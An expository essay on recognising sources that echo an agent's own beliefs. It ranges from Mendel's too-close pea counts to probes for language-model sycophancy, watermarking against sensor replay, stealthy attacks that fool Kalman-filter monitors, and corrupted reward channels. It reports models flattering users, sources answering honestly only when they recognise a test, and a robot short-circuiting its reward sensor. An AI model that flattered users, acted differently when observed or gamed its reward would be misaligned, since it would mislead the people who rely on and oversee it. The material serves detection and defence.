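The statistician Andrew Gelman objects to the identity-parade example in *Too good to be true: when overwhelming mathematics fails to convince*. He suspects the result relies heavily on treating witnesses as independent, and he sees no data on police line-ups in the paper. A commenter adds that witnesses might all agree because they noticed the same conspicuous feature, such as blond hair, even if no one did anything wrong.

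The objection about independence is serious. Suppose that in half of all crimes every witness gets a good look and picks a guilty suspect 95% of the time, and in the other half no witness gets a good look and each picks a guilty suspect 9% of the time. The average is still 52%. But if 1 in 100 parades is biased, a suspect picked by all ten witnesses is about 99% likely to be guilty, compared with 58.5% in the original model. The complaint about data is only partly fair. Gunn and colleagues assumed the rate and strength of bias, but the witnesses' accuracy comes from published experiments.

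The percentages therefore can't be relied on for real police work. The general result still holds, because it requires only that some possible fault produces agreement more reliably than honest observation does. If such a fault is possible, a long enough run of agreement will be evidence of it. The primality example is also unaffected because it doesn't depend on how witnesses behave, though its exact figures depend on the estimated rate of memory errors.

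### Mendel's peas

The best-known dispute over data that agree too well concerns Gregor Mendel's experiments with pea plants. His theory predicts fixed ratios, such as three round peas to every wrinkled one, but chance should make real counts stray from them. Fisher (1936), in *Has Mendel's Work Been Rediscovered?*, calculated a chi-square sum of 41.6 for all the experiments together, when about 84 was expected. He put the probability of so close a fit at 7 in 100,000. Pires and Branco (2010), in *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy*, simulated the experiments a million times and got about 2 in 100,000. Fisher remarked that invented data usually fit too well, because most people underestimate how often chance produces large deviations.

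Some of Mendel's counts also matched a prediction that was wrong. To test whether a plant with a dominant trait carried the hidden recessive one, he grew ten of its offspring and classed the plant as pure if none showed the recessive trait. A plant that carried it had a 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, chance of being wrongly classed as pure. Mendel expected 200 pure plants out of 600, but with these errors he should have counted about 222. He counted 201. Fisher found the same problem in another experiment, assuming that Mendel had again grown ten offspring per plant. He put the chance of a combined deviation this large towards Mendel's expectations at 1 in 444. This is stronger evidence of an echo than a close fit alone, because the counts seem to match what Mendel believed rather than what the plants should have shown.

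Fisher thought that Mendel might have been "deceived by some assistant who knew too well what was expected." *Mendel the fraud?* (Radick, 2022) describes a letter in which Fisher guessed at the motive. Mendel had repeated one experiment after a wide deviation, which meant growing 1,000 more plants, and the assistant may have wanted to spare him further discrepancies. If this speculation is right, the assistant was a source that aimed to please.

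The close fit could also have arisen without an assistant. Radick recounts that the zoologist W. F. R. Weldon noticed it in 1901 and thought Mendel must have sorted very variable peas into just two categories. If Mendel put doubtful peas in whichever category suited his theory, he could have improved the fit without meaning to. According to *Mendel: From Genes to Genome* (2022), the geneticist Weeden found that the fit was most suspicious for the traits he considered hardest to classify. Weeden also collected other geneticists' results and found that peas don't naturally produce unusually regular ratios.

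Pires and Branco propose that Mendel repeated the experiments that fitted worst and reported the better result. They suppose he did so whenever an experiment's p-value, the probability of a fit at least as bad by chance, was below about 0.2. Under this rule, 66% of simulated sets of experiments fitted worse than Mendel's, so his results no longer look remarkable. But they chose the cut-off to match his data, and Mendel reported both results in the one repetition for which he gave figures.

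Ellis, Hofer and colleagues (2019), in *Mendel's pea crosses*, deny there is anything to explain. They argue that some of the experiments may have used the same plants. If so, Fisher shouldn't have treated them as independent. They also note that Mendel didn't say how many offspring he grew per plant in the later experiment, and that he could have judged the trait from seedlings and so checked many more than ten.

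Their argument about the overall fit is weaker. The statistician A. W. F. Edwards had earlier calculated a chi-square sum of 48.9 for 84 ratios. Ellis and colleagues added four ratios that Mendel had published separately and got a sum of 86 to 91 for 88 ratios, close to what chance would produce. However, Mendel chose those four as examples of extreme results, such as a plant with 43 round peas and two wrinkled ones. By the standard formula, they contribute about 41 to the sum, nearly all of the increase. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that the extremes aren't a random selection, and they also analysed 64 ratios without listing them separately. They found no significant departure from chance in how those values were spread.

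The dispute remains open, but no one involved doubts Mendel's laws, which later experiments confirmed. Data can therefore fit a theory too well even when the theory is right.

Critics have applied similar reasoning to modern research. Gelman (2014), in *I'd like to see a preregistered replication on this one*, discusses a paper claiming that what mice learn about smells affects their offspring. All ten results the paper reported were statistically significant, which the psychologist Greg Francis argued was improbable given the size of the effects. If each experiment had a 50% chance of success, for example, all ten would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts. As with Mendel, the researchers could have left out their failures without inventing anything.

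### Why honest sources can fail the test

An agent will wrongly suspect an honest source if the questions are easier than it thinks. If the agent is 85% accurate in general but asks 40 questions on which everyone is 99% accurate, agreement on all 40 is unremarkable. The agent can check this by putting the same questions to sources that have no connection with it. If they also agree almost every time, the questions are too easy. Harder questions will distinguish an honest source from an echo, because only the honest source will start to disagree.

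Sensor readings can also seem to agree too closely with an agent's predictions if the agent overestimates the sensor's noise. The agent can measure the noise by taking repeated readings of a fixed object it has made no predictions about. If these readings also scatter less than it assumed, its noise estimate is too high. Weeden's comparison with other geneticists' peas served the same purpose.

Testing many sources produces false suspicions by chance. If an agent tests 1,000 honest sources and flags any that agree with it more than an honest source would 999 times in 1,000, it will flag one on average. The agent can divide this 1 in 1,000 threshold by the number of sources, which reduces false suspicions but makes real echoes harder to catch. It can also retest each flagged source on new questions. An honest source that was flagged by chance will probably return to its normal rate of disagreement.

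A similar error occurs if the agent keeps watching one source and stops as soon as the record looks suspicious. An honest source that agrees 74.5% of the time has only a 3.9% chance of agreeing on any 11 given questions, but it will produce a run of 11 agreements after 96 questions on average. A record that ends in a streak, with ordinary disagreements before it, is a sign of this error. To avoid it, the agent can fix the number of questions in advance or keep a running likelihood ratio for a pure echo against an honest source, starting with the first question. Each agreement multiplies the ratio by 1/0.745, and a disagreement reduces it to zero. An honest source has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever pushing this ratio above 1,000, whenever the agent stops.

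Correlated mistakes are the hardest problem. Suppose two honest observers rely on the same data and are each 85% accurate. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on 2.25% of questions. If both are wrong on 10% instead, they agree 90% of the time, and the probability that they agree on 40 questions out of 40 rises from 8 in a million to 1.5%. Shared mistakes also stop being good evidence of copying, since an honest source like this would repeat two-thirds of the agent's errors. Old records can sometimes settle whether the source is echoing the agent. If it agreed with the agent just as often before it could have known the agent's views, the agreement must have another cause.

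## Varying what the source knows of the agent's beliefs

An agent can test directly whether a source echoes its views by changing what the source knows of them and seeing whether the source's reports change too. This test, called a *probe*, doesn't require old records. Unlike counting agreements, it can distinguish an echo from an honest source that shares the agent's mistakes, because the honest source gives the same answer whichever view the agent expresses. The agent also doesn't need to know how hard the questions are or how accurate the source is, because neither depends on the view it expresses.

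### Four probes

The easiest precaution is to ask before revealing a view. The valve agent can ask "Does this valve withstand 200 °C?" instead of saying it thinks so and asking for confirmation. *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 440 prompts built from 40 debatable questions. Each prompt either asked the question or expressed a view on it. The models showed almost no sycophancy when asked plain questions. Their sycophancy scores were about 24 percentage points higher when the prompt expressed a view, and rose with the user's certainty. Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering reduced sycophancy more than telling it not to be sycophantic. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, because the two language models that graded the answers also scored flattery and validation, and a plain question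 gives a model little to flatter.

Asking before revealing a view protects the agent but doesn't show whether the source would have echoed it. To find out, the agent can have the source commit to an answer, then reveal an opposing view and ask again. The first answer is useful evidence about the world, and a change without any new argument suggests that the source is deferring to the agent. Some sources change their answers even when no view is revealed, so the agent should also ask again without revealing one. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran this comparison on eleven recent models, replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection. Even without an objection, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed up to 26% of its answers on some arithmetic problems.

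In a more informative test, the agent asks the source questions while stating one of two opposite views, chosen each time by coin toss. Unlike the agent's real views, a view chosen this way doesn't depend on the facts. An agent that doesn't want to lie can attribute the view to somebody else, although this may understate the echo. Dubois and colleagues found slightly less sycophancy when a view was introduced with "the user believes" than with "I believe".

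The most demanding probe is to plant a harmless, distinctive falsehood and check whether other sources repeat it. The valve agent could mention to one supplier that it is working from "revision 7C" of the data sheet, when no such revision exists. If a blog post about the valve later cites revision 7C, its author probably drew on the agent's message, even if three other people rewrote the text first. The agent can also learn which route the information took by planting a different detail with each source.

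Suppose an echoing source would repeat the detail half the time, and an independent one would produce it by chance once in 1,000 cases. Seeing the detail repeated then multiplies the odds of an echo by 500, while not seeing it only about halves them, because an echoing source may have left it out. Repeating the detail proves only that the source used the agent's text. An engineer might copy the revision number from the agent and still test the valve herself.

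### Estimating the echo rate

Random assignment lets the agent estimate e, the echo rate in the earlier model, where the source repeats the agent's view with probability e and otherwise looks for itself. Let q be the share of questions to which the source answers "yes" when it looks. If the agent expresses "yes", the source answers "yes" with probability e + (1 − e)q. If the agent expresses "no", the source answers "yes" with probability (1 − e)q. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives e.

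Suppose the agent asks 50 questions under each view and the source answers "yes" to 90% and 40% of them. The estimate of e is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.5. Its standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) ≈ 0.081,

so the 95% margin is about 0.16 either way. The agent can also recover q, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. It can then put its estimate of e into the earlier formula to find out what the source's agreement is worth.

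Low echo rates take more questions to detect. If e is 0.1 and q is 0.5, the agent needs about 190 questions under each view to reduce the margin to 0.1. With a source that forgets earlier questions, such as a chatbot in a new session, the agent can ask each question under both views. If the source's honest answer stays the same, the two answers differ only when it echoes, so 35 questions asked twice give the same margin.

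The difference is the rate at which the source echoes the agent minus the rate at which it contradicts the agent. The source described earlier, which echoes the agent 50% of the time and contradicts it 30% of the time, would produce a difference of 0.2. The estimate is an average over the questions asked, so an agent that asks easy questions may learn little about how the source behaves on hard ones.

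### Measuring sycophancy in language models

Sycophancy researchers make similar comparisons but vary different things, so their rates don't estimate the same quantity. One example is SycEval, the 2025 benchmark behind the range of 50% to 70% that Chandra and colleagues used for e. On mathematics problems, it reported sycophancy in 61.75% of cases when the user objected before the model answered and 56.52% when the user objected afterwards. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, point out that the early objections always named another answer, while the two mildest kinds of late objection only told the model it was wrong.

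The audit added the missing version, a late objection that names an answer. In tests on three small open models, naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the early one had less effect than the late one in three of five tests, the opposite of SycEval's result. SycEval's figures cover different models and all four strengths of objection, so the audit's results can't be used to correct them.

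Huang and Zhang found that the form of the objection also changes which models look sycophantic. On 240 moral questions, they measured how much more often a model reversed its verdict when the user objected than when the objection was deleted. The table shows the increase in percentage points for four of the models.

| Model | User states the opposite opinion fairly confidently | User hesitantly disputes the answer without giving an opinion |
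|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, rankings under the two kinds of pressure were almost unrelated (average correlation −0.01). An agent that tested GPT-5 mini only by disputing its answers would greatly underestimate how often the model adopts a stated opinion.

The effect of a stated opinion also varied widely between questions. For Sonnet 5, it was 91.7 percentage points on the ten questions where the model's own answers had varied most, compared with 17.5 on those where it had always given the same answer. An agent usually seeks a second opinion on hard questions, so the average may understate the effect in those cases.

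Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain part of this by separating a model's firmness from the influence of the user's claim. Let p₀ be the model's probabilities before the claim and p its probabilities afterwards. For the model's own answer â and the user's answer x,

gap = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x),

push = gap − (log p(â) − log p(x)).

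The gap is the lead of the model's answer, and the push is how much of that lead the claim removes. The model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the gap. A claim with a push of 3 can overturn a lead of 1 (odds of about 2.7 to 1) but not a lead of 5 (about 150 to 1), although it influences the model equally in both cases. A model may therefore rarely change its answers because their leads are large, even when the answers are wrong, and not because the user's opinion has no effect on it.

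Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from before and after the training that turns them into assistants. That training made the models firmer, so they changed fewer answers when the question came with an opinion. The trained versions adopted a wrong opinion on 12% to 52% of the questions they could answer correctly, and on 61% to 100% when the user stated the same opinion after the model had answered. In that second case, most of the models gave up firm answers almost as readily as uncertain ones. Having such a model answer before it hears the agent's opinion therefore gives the agent one useful answer, but doesn't make the model keep that answer afterward. The models are old and small, and the test recorded only a single-letter answer with no written reasoning.

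*SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares how often a model gives an answer when nudged towards it and when nudged away from it, much like the estimate of e, but it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two shares instead of their difference. Shares of 90% and 40% give a score of 0.35 and shares of 60% and 10% give 0.78, though the difference is 0.5 in both cases. A very small share when nudged away raises the score sharply. Mistral Large 3 scored 5.97 in one test, which is possible only if it never picked the answer when nudged away from it, because picking it even 1% of the time would have limited the score to 2.

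*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) counts a question as sycophantic if at least one wrong opinion changes the model's answer. If each of three wrong opinions independently changed the answer 20% of the time, 49% of questions would count as sycophantic. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports four rates of change, depending on whether the model's first answer and the user's opinion were correct, so dropping a wrong answer for the user's right one isn't counted as the same error as dropping a right answer for the user's wrong one.

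In the broadest recent survey, *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) asked 106 models about 20 personal choices, such as what to name a cat, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Stating a preference, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", drew 24 percentage points more agreement on average than the neutral question, with an increase in 105 of the models. The models answered "yes" to 48% of the neutral questions, so the echo rate is very roughly 0.24/0.52 = 0.46. But a person's preference is a reason to choose one cat's name over another, so some of this agreement is reasonable, and the figure shouldn't be applied to factual questions.

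### Secret noise in control signals

Engineers can probe a sensor in a similar way. Suppose an attacker records a tank's level sensor during normal operation, then replays the recording to the controller while he interferes with the tank. The readings are real, so their residuals look normal. With *physical watermarking*, the controller adds a small, secret, random amount to each command and checks that the readings respond to it. The recording fails this check because it contains only responses to old commands. Unlike in a probe with stated opinions, an honest sensor should react here, because the noise changes the tank itself.

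A simple model shows how this works. The level changes according to

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t),

where u is the command and w is natural disturbance with variance σ². The controller sets u(t) = −K·y(t) + d(t), where y is the sensor reading, K is the strength of its correction and d is the secret noise, with variance s². If the sensor is accurate, the residual r(t+1) = y(t+1) − a·y(t) − u(t) is just the disturbance w(t).

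During a replay, the controller reacts to the old readings as it did when the attacker recorded them. Everything cancels except the disturbance and the noise, and the residual becomes w′(t) + d′(t) − d(t), where the primes mark values from the time of the recording. Without the watermark, this would be an ordinary disturbance and the replay would pass unnoticed. With it, the old noise is present and the new noise is missing. The controller can test for this by averaging the product of its noise and the residual over n readings:

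T = (1/n) Σ d(t)·r(t+1).

T averages zero for an honest sensor and −s² for a replay. Suppose the noise has half the standard deviation of the natural disturbance, and the controller accepts false alarms in 5% of tests. The controller will catch about two-thirds of replays within 20 readings and 99% within 100. The chi-square sum from the previous section also rises during a replay, because the residuals' variance grows from σ² to σ² + 2s². But that test doesn't use the controller's record of its own noise, and it catches only about 40% of replays within 20 readings and 89% within 100.

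The watermark also makes the tank's level vary more. In this model, it multiplies the variance by 1 + s²/σ², so watermark noise half as large as the disturbance adds 25% to the variance and 12% to the typical deviation. Halving the noise cuts the added variance to about 6%, but the controller then needs roughly four times as many readings to detect a replay equally well. The controller can also limit the added variation by using the watermark only some of the time, but it may then miss the start of an attack.

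An attacker who can read the commands can defeat the test by calculating how the tank should respond and inventing readings to match. An attacker who can see the controller's predictions doesn't need a model of the tank, because the predictions already include the effect of the noise. He can repeat them with a little random variation. The watermark can therefore expose an old recording but not an echo of the controller's current predictions.

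It also does not expose an attacker who alters live readings without replacing them. If he gradually raises the readings until they are a metre too high, they still respond to the noise. Once the error is constant, it also leaves the residuals unchanged in a tank whose level stays put when the controller does nothing (a = 1).

### Paying sources for new information

An agent that pays its sources can try to make echoing unprofitable. One simple rule is to pay a source when its report matches that of another randomly chosen source, but this rewards popular answers. Suppose 80% of earlier reviewers liked a product. A new customer who dislikes it may still think there is a 60% chance that the next reviewer will like it. If each match earns 1, she expects to earn 0.6 by praising the product and 0.4 by complaining honestly.

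*Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017) corrects this by paying more for matches on unexpected answers. The rule pays a source C/R(r) if its report r matches another source's report, and nothing otherwise, where C is a constant and R(r) is the public prior for r, usually its share of earlier reports. With C = 1 and priors of 0.8 for "good" and 0.2 for "bad", each source receives 1/0.8 = 1.25 for a match on "good" and 1/0.2 = 5 for a match on "bad".

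A source that knows only the public prior expects 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 for reporting "good" and 0.2 × 5 = 1 for reporting "bad", so it gains nothing by favoring the popular view. The agent can subtract 1 from every payment so that an uninformed source expects zero. The dissatisfied customer expects 0.4 × 5 = 2 for an honest complaint and 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75 for praise. If her beliefs are consistent with the prior, a satisfied customer expects an 85% chance of another "good" report, worth about 1.06. Customers who try the product and report honestly earn 1.25 on average, 0.25 more than those who don't try it. The agent must set C high enough for that difference to cover the effort of trying it.

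The rule assumes that when one source observes something, the probability that another source observes the same thing rises proportionally more than the probability that it observes anything else. Sources must also start from the same prior, expect others to be honest, and not collude. If all sources agree to report "bad", every report matches and pays 5, and no source can gain by being honest alone.

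The agent must also hide its private view from the sources. The rule removes the reward for repeating the *public* prior, but if two sources know that the agent privately expects "bad", they can each report "bad" and collect 5 without looking at the product or speaking to each other.

### How probes fail

A probe changes only the belief the agent expresses, and the source may know the real one. A chatbot with a memory of earlier conversations, or an employee who has watched the agent order 50 of the valves, can ignore the stated view and echo the real one. The source's answers then won't change with the stated view, so the estimate of e will be near zero even if the source always echoes the agent. Starting a new session or having a stranger ask on the agent's behalf removes some of the clues to the agent's real belief. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, conveying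 an opinion over several rounds or through a description affected all three models more than stating it once, so a single stated opinion may also be too weak a probe.

A source may also resist one probe's wording but still echo the agent in other ways. Parikh found that many recent models agreed less often when asked "Luna is the better choice, right?" than when asked the neutral question. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 percentage points less often with this wording, but 48 points more often when the user had "settled on" the name. Nearly all the models also agreed more with a hesitant "maybe?" than with "right?". If developers train models against one familiar wording, a test that keeps using it will make the models appear to have stopped echoing. The measured effect also depends on the neutral question. Adding "right?" lowered agreement by 17 points on average compared with "Should I go with Luna?",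 but by only 1.4 points compared with a question that listed both names.

The position of a formatting instruction can affect the result. When Gupta and colleagues moved one from the user's objection to the original question, one small model gave in to the objection 19 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often, on the same questions. An agent should therefore vary the wording of its probes between comparisons, but change only the stated view within each one.

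A source that recognises probes can answer them honestly and still echo the agent in ordinary use. If it echoes the agent 50% of the time in ordinary use but recognises 80% of probes and answers those honestly, the agent will measure an echo rate of only 10%. Parikh notes that a recent model might treat a forced yes-or-no question on a matter of taste as a test. The best protection is to randomise the view the agent states when it asks questions whose answers it needs. The source then can't treat tests differently from ordinary use, because every test is also an ordinary question.

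False statements can mislead honest sources too. An engineer who is 80% sure that a valve is safe, and who believes the agent is right nine times in ten, should change her mind if the agent tells her it is unsafe. Her probability that the valve is safe should fall to 31% (from odds of 4 to 1 to odds of 4 to 9). Her answer is then an echo, because it depends on what the agent told her, but it isn't flattery. She may also act on the false statement or pass it on, so the agent should choose statements that are safe to believe for a while, keep a record of them and correct them afterwards. The agent can avoid much of the problem by asking her what she measured instead of what she concludes.

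## Why consistency checks cannot certify observations

A source that can see a controller's predictions can defeat a secret watermark by repeating those predictions with a little random variation. No analysis of the same readings would expose it. The same limit applies to every self-consistency check, whether the agent compares sensor readings with its predictions, new documents with its memory, or one of its answers with another.

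### The argument

The argument has two premises:

1. The result of a self-consistency check depends only on the reports and on what the agent already has, such as its model, its memory and any random choices it makes.
2. A source that knows the agent's model can produce reports with exactly the probability distribution that the model predicts for an honest source.

If the model is accurate, a skilled manipulator's reports have the same distribution as honest ones, so the check flags both equally often. Passing the check therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between an honest source and a skilled manipulator. Kawada and Kellis's argument that a text can't prove its own origin is a special case of this.

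Few sources imitate honest reports perfectly. The *total variation distance* (TV) between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. An alarm is an event, so if TV is the distance between the distributions of manipulated and honest reports,

P(alarm | manipulated) ≤ P(alarm | honest) + TV.

Suppose readings have normally distributed noise and a source shifts each one by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. For a single reading, the total variation distance between the shifted and unshifted distributions is 0.04, so a check with a 5% false alarm rate catches the shift at most 9% of the time. If the noise is independent across readings, this upper limit rises to 43% for 100 readings and 94% for 1,000.

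The first premise is true by definition. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent still has only the same reports to reason from. The argument fails only if the agent has information that the source couldn't match, such as a watermark the source doesn't know or the sight of water on the floor. An *independent channel* is a way of observing the world that the suspected source can neither read nor alter.

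The second premise is more demanding because the source must know the model, control every report the check uses and be able to calculate convincing replacements. Copying the model may also expose the source if the model is wrong. For example, if the agent overestimates a sensor's noise, readings that match the model will scatter more than the sensor's real ones, and an agent with old, trustworthy readings could notice the change. But a source that has recorded genuine readings can imitate those instead of the model.

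### A filter that loses its target

A Kalman filter shows how badly an agent can go wrong while passing every test. Suppose a filter tracks a buoy drifting along a line. Each minute, the buoy moves by a random amount with variance 1, and a sensor measures its position with an error of variance 1 (in square metres):

x(t+1) = x(t) + w(t),

y(t) = x(t) + v(t).

Here x is the position, y the reading, w the drift and v the sensor's error. Let P be the error variance of the filter's prediction just before a reading. The reading reduces the variance to P/(P + 1), and the next minute's drift adds 1. Once the filter has settled down, these effects balance:

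P = P/(P + 1) + 1, so P² = P + 1 and P ≈ 1.618.

The residual (reading minus prediction) has variance P + 1 = 2.618. After each reading, the filter moves its estimate by a fraction K = P/(P + 1) ≈ 0.618 of the residual. It then reports an error variance of 0.618, or a typical error of 0.79 metres.

Suppose an attacker replaces each minute's reading with the filter's own prediction plus fresh random noise of variance 2.618. The residual is then only this noise, so it has the right distribution and is independent of earlier residuals. Every test of the residuals, including the test for agreement that is too close, raises alarms as often as it would with real readings.

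The estimate no longer depends on the buoy. Each minute, it moves by 0.618 times the noise, which has a variance of 2.618, so the variance of that movement is 0.618² × 2.618 = 1. The estimate therefore drifts exactly as a real buoy would. The actual buoy drifts independently with the same variance, so the variance of the error grows by 2 a minute.

| Minutes since the attack began | Error variance the filter reports | True error variance | True error variance if the agent had switched the sensor off |
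|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 20.6 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 100.6 | 50.6 |

After 50 minutes, the typical error is about 10 metres. The agent would have done better without the sensor, and would have known that its error was growing. The noise that the attacker adds to hide the echo makes the estimate worse. Without it, the variance of the error would have grown by only 1 square metre a minute, as it would with no sensor, but the residuals would all have been zero.

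The attacker doesn't need to see the predictions. He can simulate a second buoy that starts in the same place and send noisy measurements of it. The filter tracks the simulated buoy correctly while the real one drifts away. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) proves that, for a class of nonlinear systems, an attacker can similarly push the real state arbitrarily far from the simulated one.

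The attacker can do more damage if he also sees the true readings. In some remote systems, the sensor runs its own filter and sends its residual z to a distant estimator. Chattopadhyay and Mitra (2018), in *Security against false data injection attack in cyber-physical systems*, describe a known attack that replaces z with Tz + b, where T is a fixed multiplier and b is random noise with just enough variance to keep the residual's total variance unchanged. For the buoy, the error variance then grows by 2(1 − T) a minute. An honest channel has T = 1 and no growth, and the forged readings above have T = 0. With T = −1, the attacker reverses the sign of every residual, so the filter corrects in the wrong direction and the error variance grows by 4 a minute. Even with T = 0.9, the error variance reaches about 10.6 after 50 minutes.

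Liu, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *An Optimal Linear Attack Strategy on Remote State Estimation*, prove that a linear attack that also uses past attack signals can sometimes do more damage than earlier linear attacks. *Distribution-Free Budgeted Stealthy Attack Scheduling for Remote State Estimation* (2026) drops the assumption that noise is normally distributed and studies a system in which the sensor's own filter stays accurate while errors accumulate in the remote estimate.

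The error can grow without limit here because nothing pulls the buoy back. If a mooring pulled the buoy 10% closer each minute before it drifted, the error variance under the T = 0 attack would level off at about 9.9. An agent that ignored the sensor and always guessed the mooring's position would have an error variance of only 5.3.

### What imperfect knowledge costs an attacker

*Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) calls an attack *strictly stealthy* if no detector can catch it more often than that detector raises false alarms. This requires the attacked readings to have exactly the same distribution as readings without an attack, as in the buoy example.

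They also define a weaker standard, *ε-stealthiness*. A detector that always keeps its chance of missing the attack below a fixed level can reduce its false alarm probability by collecting more readings. Under an ε-stealthy attack, that probability falls no faster than about e^(−εk) over k readings. The number ε is an upper limit on the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* per reading, which measures how different two distributions are and is zero only if they are identical.

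Some mistakes expose an attacker faster than others. Suppose he believes that the filter's residuals have variance 3, when the true variance is 2.618, and adds noise accordingly. Each reading then contributes a divergence of about 0.005. A chi-square test with a 5% false alarm rate detects him about 26% of the time within 100 readings and 92% of the time within 1,000. Collecting more readings helps the agent because the attacker makes the same mistake in every one.

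A mistake about the buoy's starting position matters much less. If the attacker simulates a buoy that starts 1 metre away from the filter's estimate, the first residual shifts by 1 metre on average. But the filter moves towards the new position, so the next two residuals shift by only 0.38 and 0.15 metres on average, and the effect soon disappears. With a 5% false alarm rate, the bound limits detection to about 31%, and the best possible test detects the attacker only 16% of the time, however long the agent watches. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* uses the same effect. The attacker's simulated state quickly converges with the state the system would have had without the attack, so the total divergence b stays finite and no detector's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by more than √(1 − e^(−b)).

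A sensor with a sudden constant error of 1 metre produces the same brief disturbance in the residuals. A second sensor without the error makes it easy to find, because the gap between their readings doesn't shrink. If both sensors have noise of variance 1, the agent can detect the error with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate after about 22 pairs of readings. Dong and Teixeira (2026), in *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence*, study constant errors that an attacker adds to some of a system's sensors. They prove that a Kalman filter gives the best chance of detection when the error first appears, whichever sensors the attacker controls, and calculate other filter settings for later moments.

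The result by Bai and colleagues might seem to contradict the buoy example, because they prove that a strictly stealthy attacker can't make the estimate any worse. But their attacker changes the commands sent to a machine, while its sensor keeps reporting what really happens. For a system with one sensor, they show that ε limits how far an attacker can increase the residuals' variance. The largest possible factor δ satisfies

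δ = 2ε + 1 + ln δ.

The example's divergence of 0.005 gives a δ of about 1.146. If the buoy had a motor and the attacker controlled only the motor, he could raise the variance of the prediction error from 1.618 to 2.0. An attacker who replaced the readings could make the variance grow without limit while being just as hard to detect. Keeping the readings genuine therefore protects the agent far more than a more sensitive test for forged ones.

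### When the reward is corrupt

The same problem arises in *reinforcement learning*, where a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards as a measure of how well it is doing, and learns to collect as much reward as possible. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading.

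In their model, each state s of the world, such as "in the shower", has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent observes only

R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s)),

where C_s is a corruption function that can differ between states. The agent's *regret* is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the true rewards.

In their "no free lunch" theorem, Everitt and colleagues prove that if any true rewards and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Their proof pairs each world with another in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both, and its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 per step.

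Suppose a robot collects 90 units of true reward over 100 steps, in a world where the best behaviour collects 100 and the worst collects nothing. In the mirror world, the robot collects only 10, although 100 is again possible. No behaviour can keep the regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, below 50 in both worlds. A robot that avoids the shower and bakes cakes instead may be in a world where the shower reading is right and the reward for cakes is corrupt.

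This theorem allows any corruption, so its negative conclusion isn't surprising. Everitt and colleagues have a more worrying second result, which assumes that at most a few states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that most risky states have reasonably high true rewards. Ordinary learners can still fail almost completely, and so can an agent that knows rewards may be corrupt and uses them only as evidence about the true ones. With ten risky states, both can have a long-run regret of 0.9 per step.

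Two corrupt states are enough to cause this failure. After trying every state, the agent settles on the one it thinks best. Its observations fit a world where this state has the lowest true reward and the state with the worst reading has the highest. The agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never gets a reading that could contradict a false one.

Learning becomes possible if the agent can also get information about a state from elsewhere, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled* feedback. The robot might hear a story about showers while it is in the kitchen, or a supervisor might evaluate a recording of the robot in the shower. Their example has two states, A and B, of which at most one is corrupt, and rewards of 0 or 1.

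| Feedback | Observed from A | Observed from B | True rewards (A, B) that remain possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the current state only | A = 0 | B = 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) |
| About both states | A = 0, B = 1 | A = 0, B = 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any other answer would mean that both states were corrupt. More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn every true reward as long as it can observe each one either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. At most q of those observations are wrong, so the majority is right. If the agent treats observed rewards as evidence about the true ones, its average regret then falls to zero over time.

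The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is when it receives the feedback, not on which state the feedback concerns. A faulty sensor in the shower fits this assumption, but a supervisor with a mistaken view of showers doesn't, because the robot would hear the same mistake in every room. The agent must also know an upper limit on the number of corrupt states. The proof relies on random exploration, and its bound on the learning time grows exponentially with the distance between states, so the result is far from a practical method.

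An agent without outside feedback can limit the damage from corrupt rewards by choosing randomly among states with high observed rewards instead of always choosing the highest. If there are 100 such states and five are corrupt, a random choice lands in a corrupt state 5% of the time. An agent that always picks the highest reading could end up in one permanently. Everitt and colleagues find that this randomisation can help when high-reward states greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

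### Answers that are wrong every time

When a language model repeatedly samples answers to one question, it acts as its own source. If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong. But if they agree, the model may still be making the same mistake every time.

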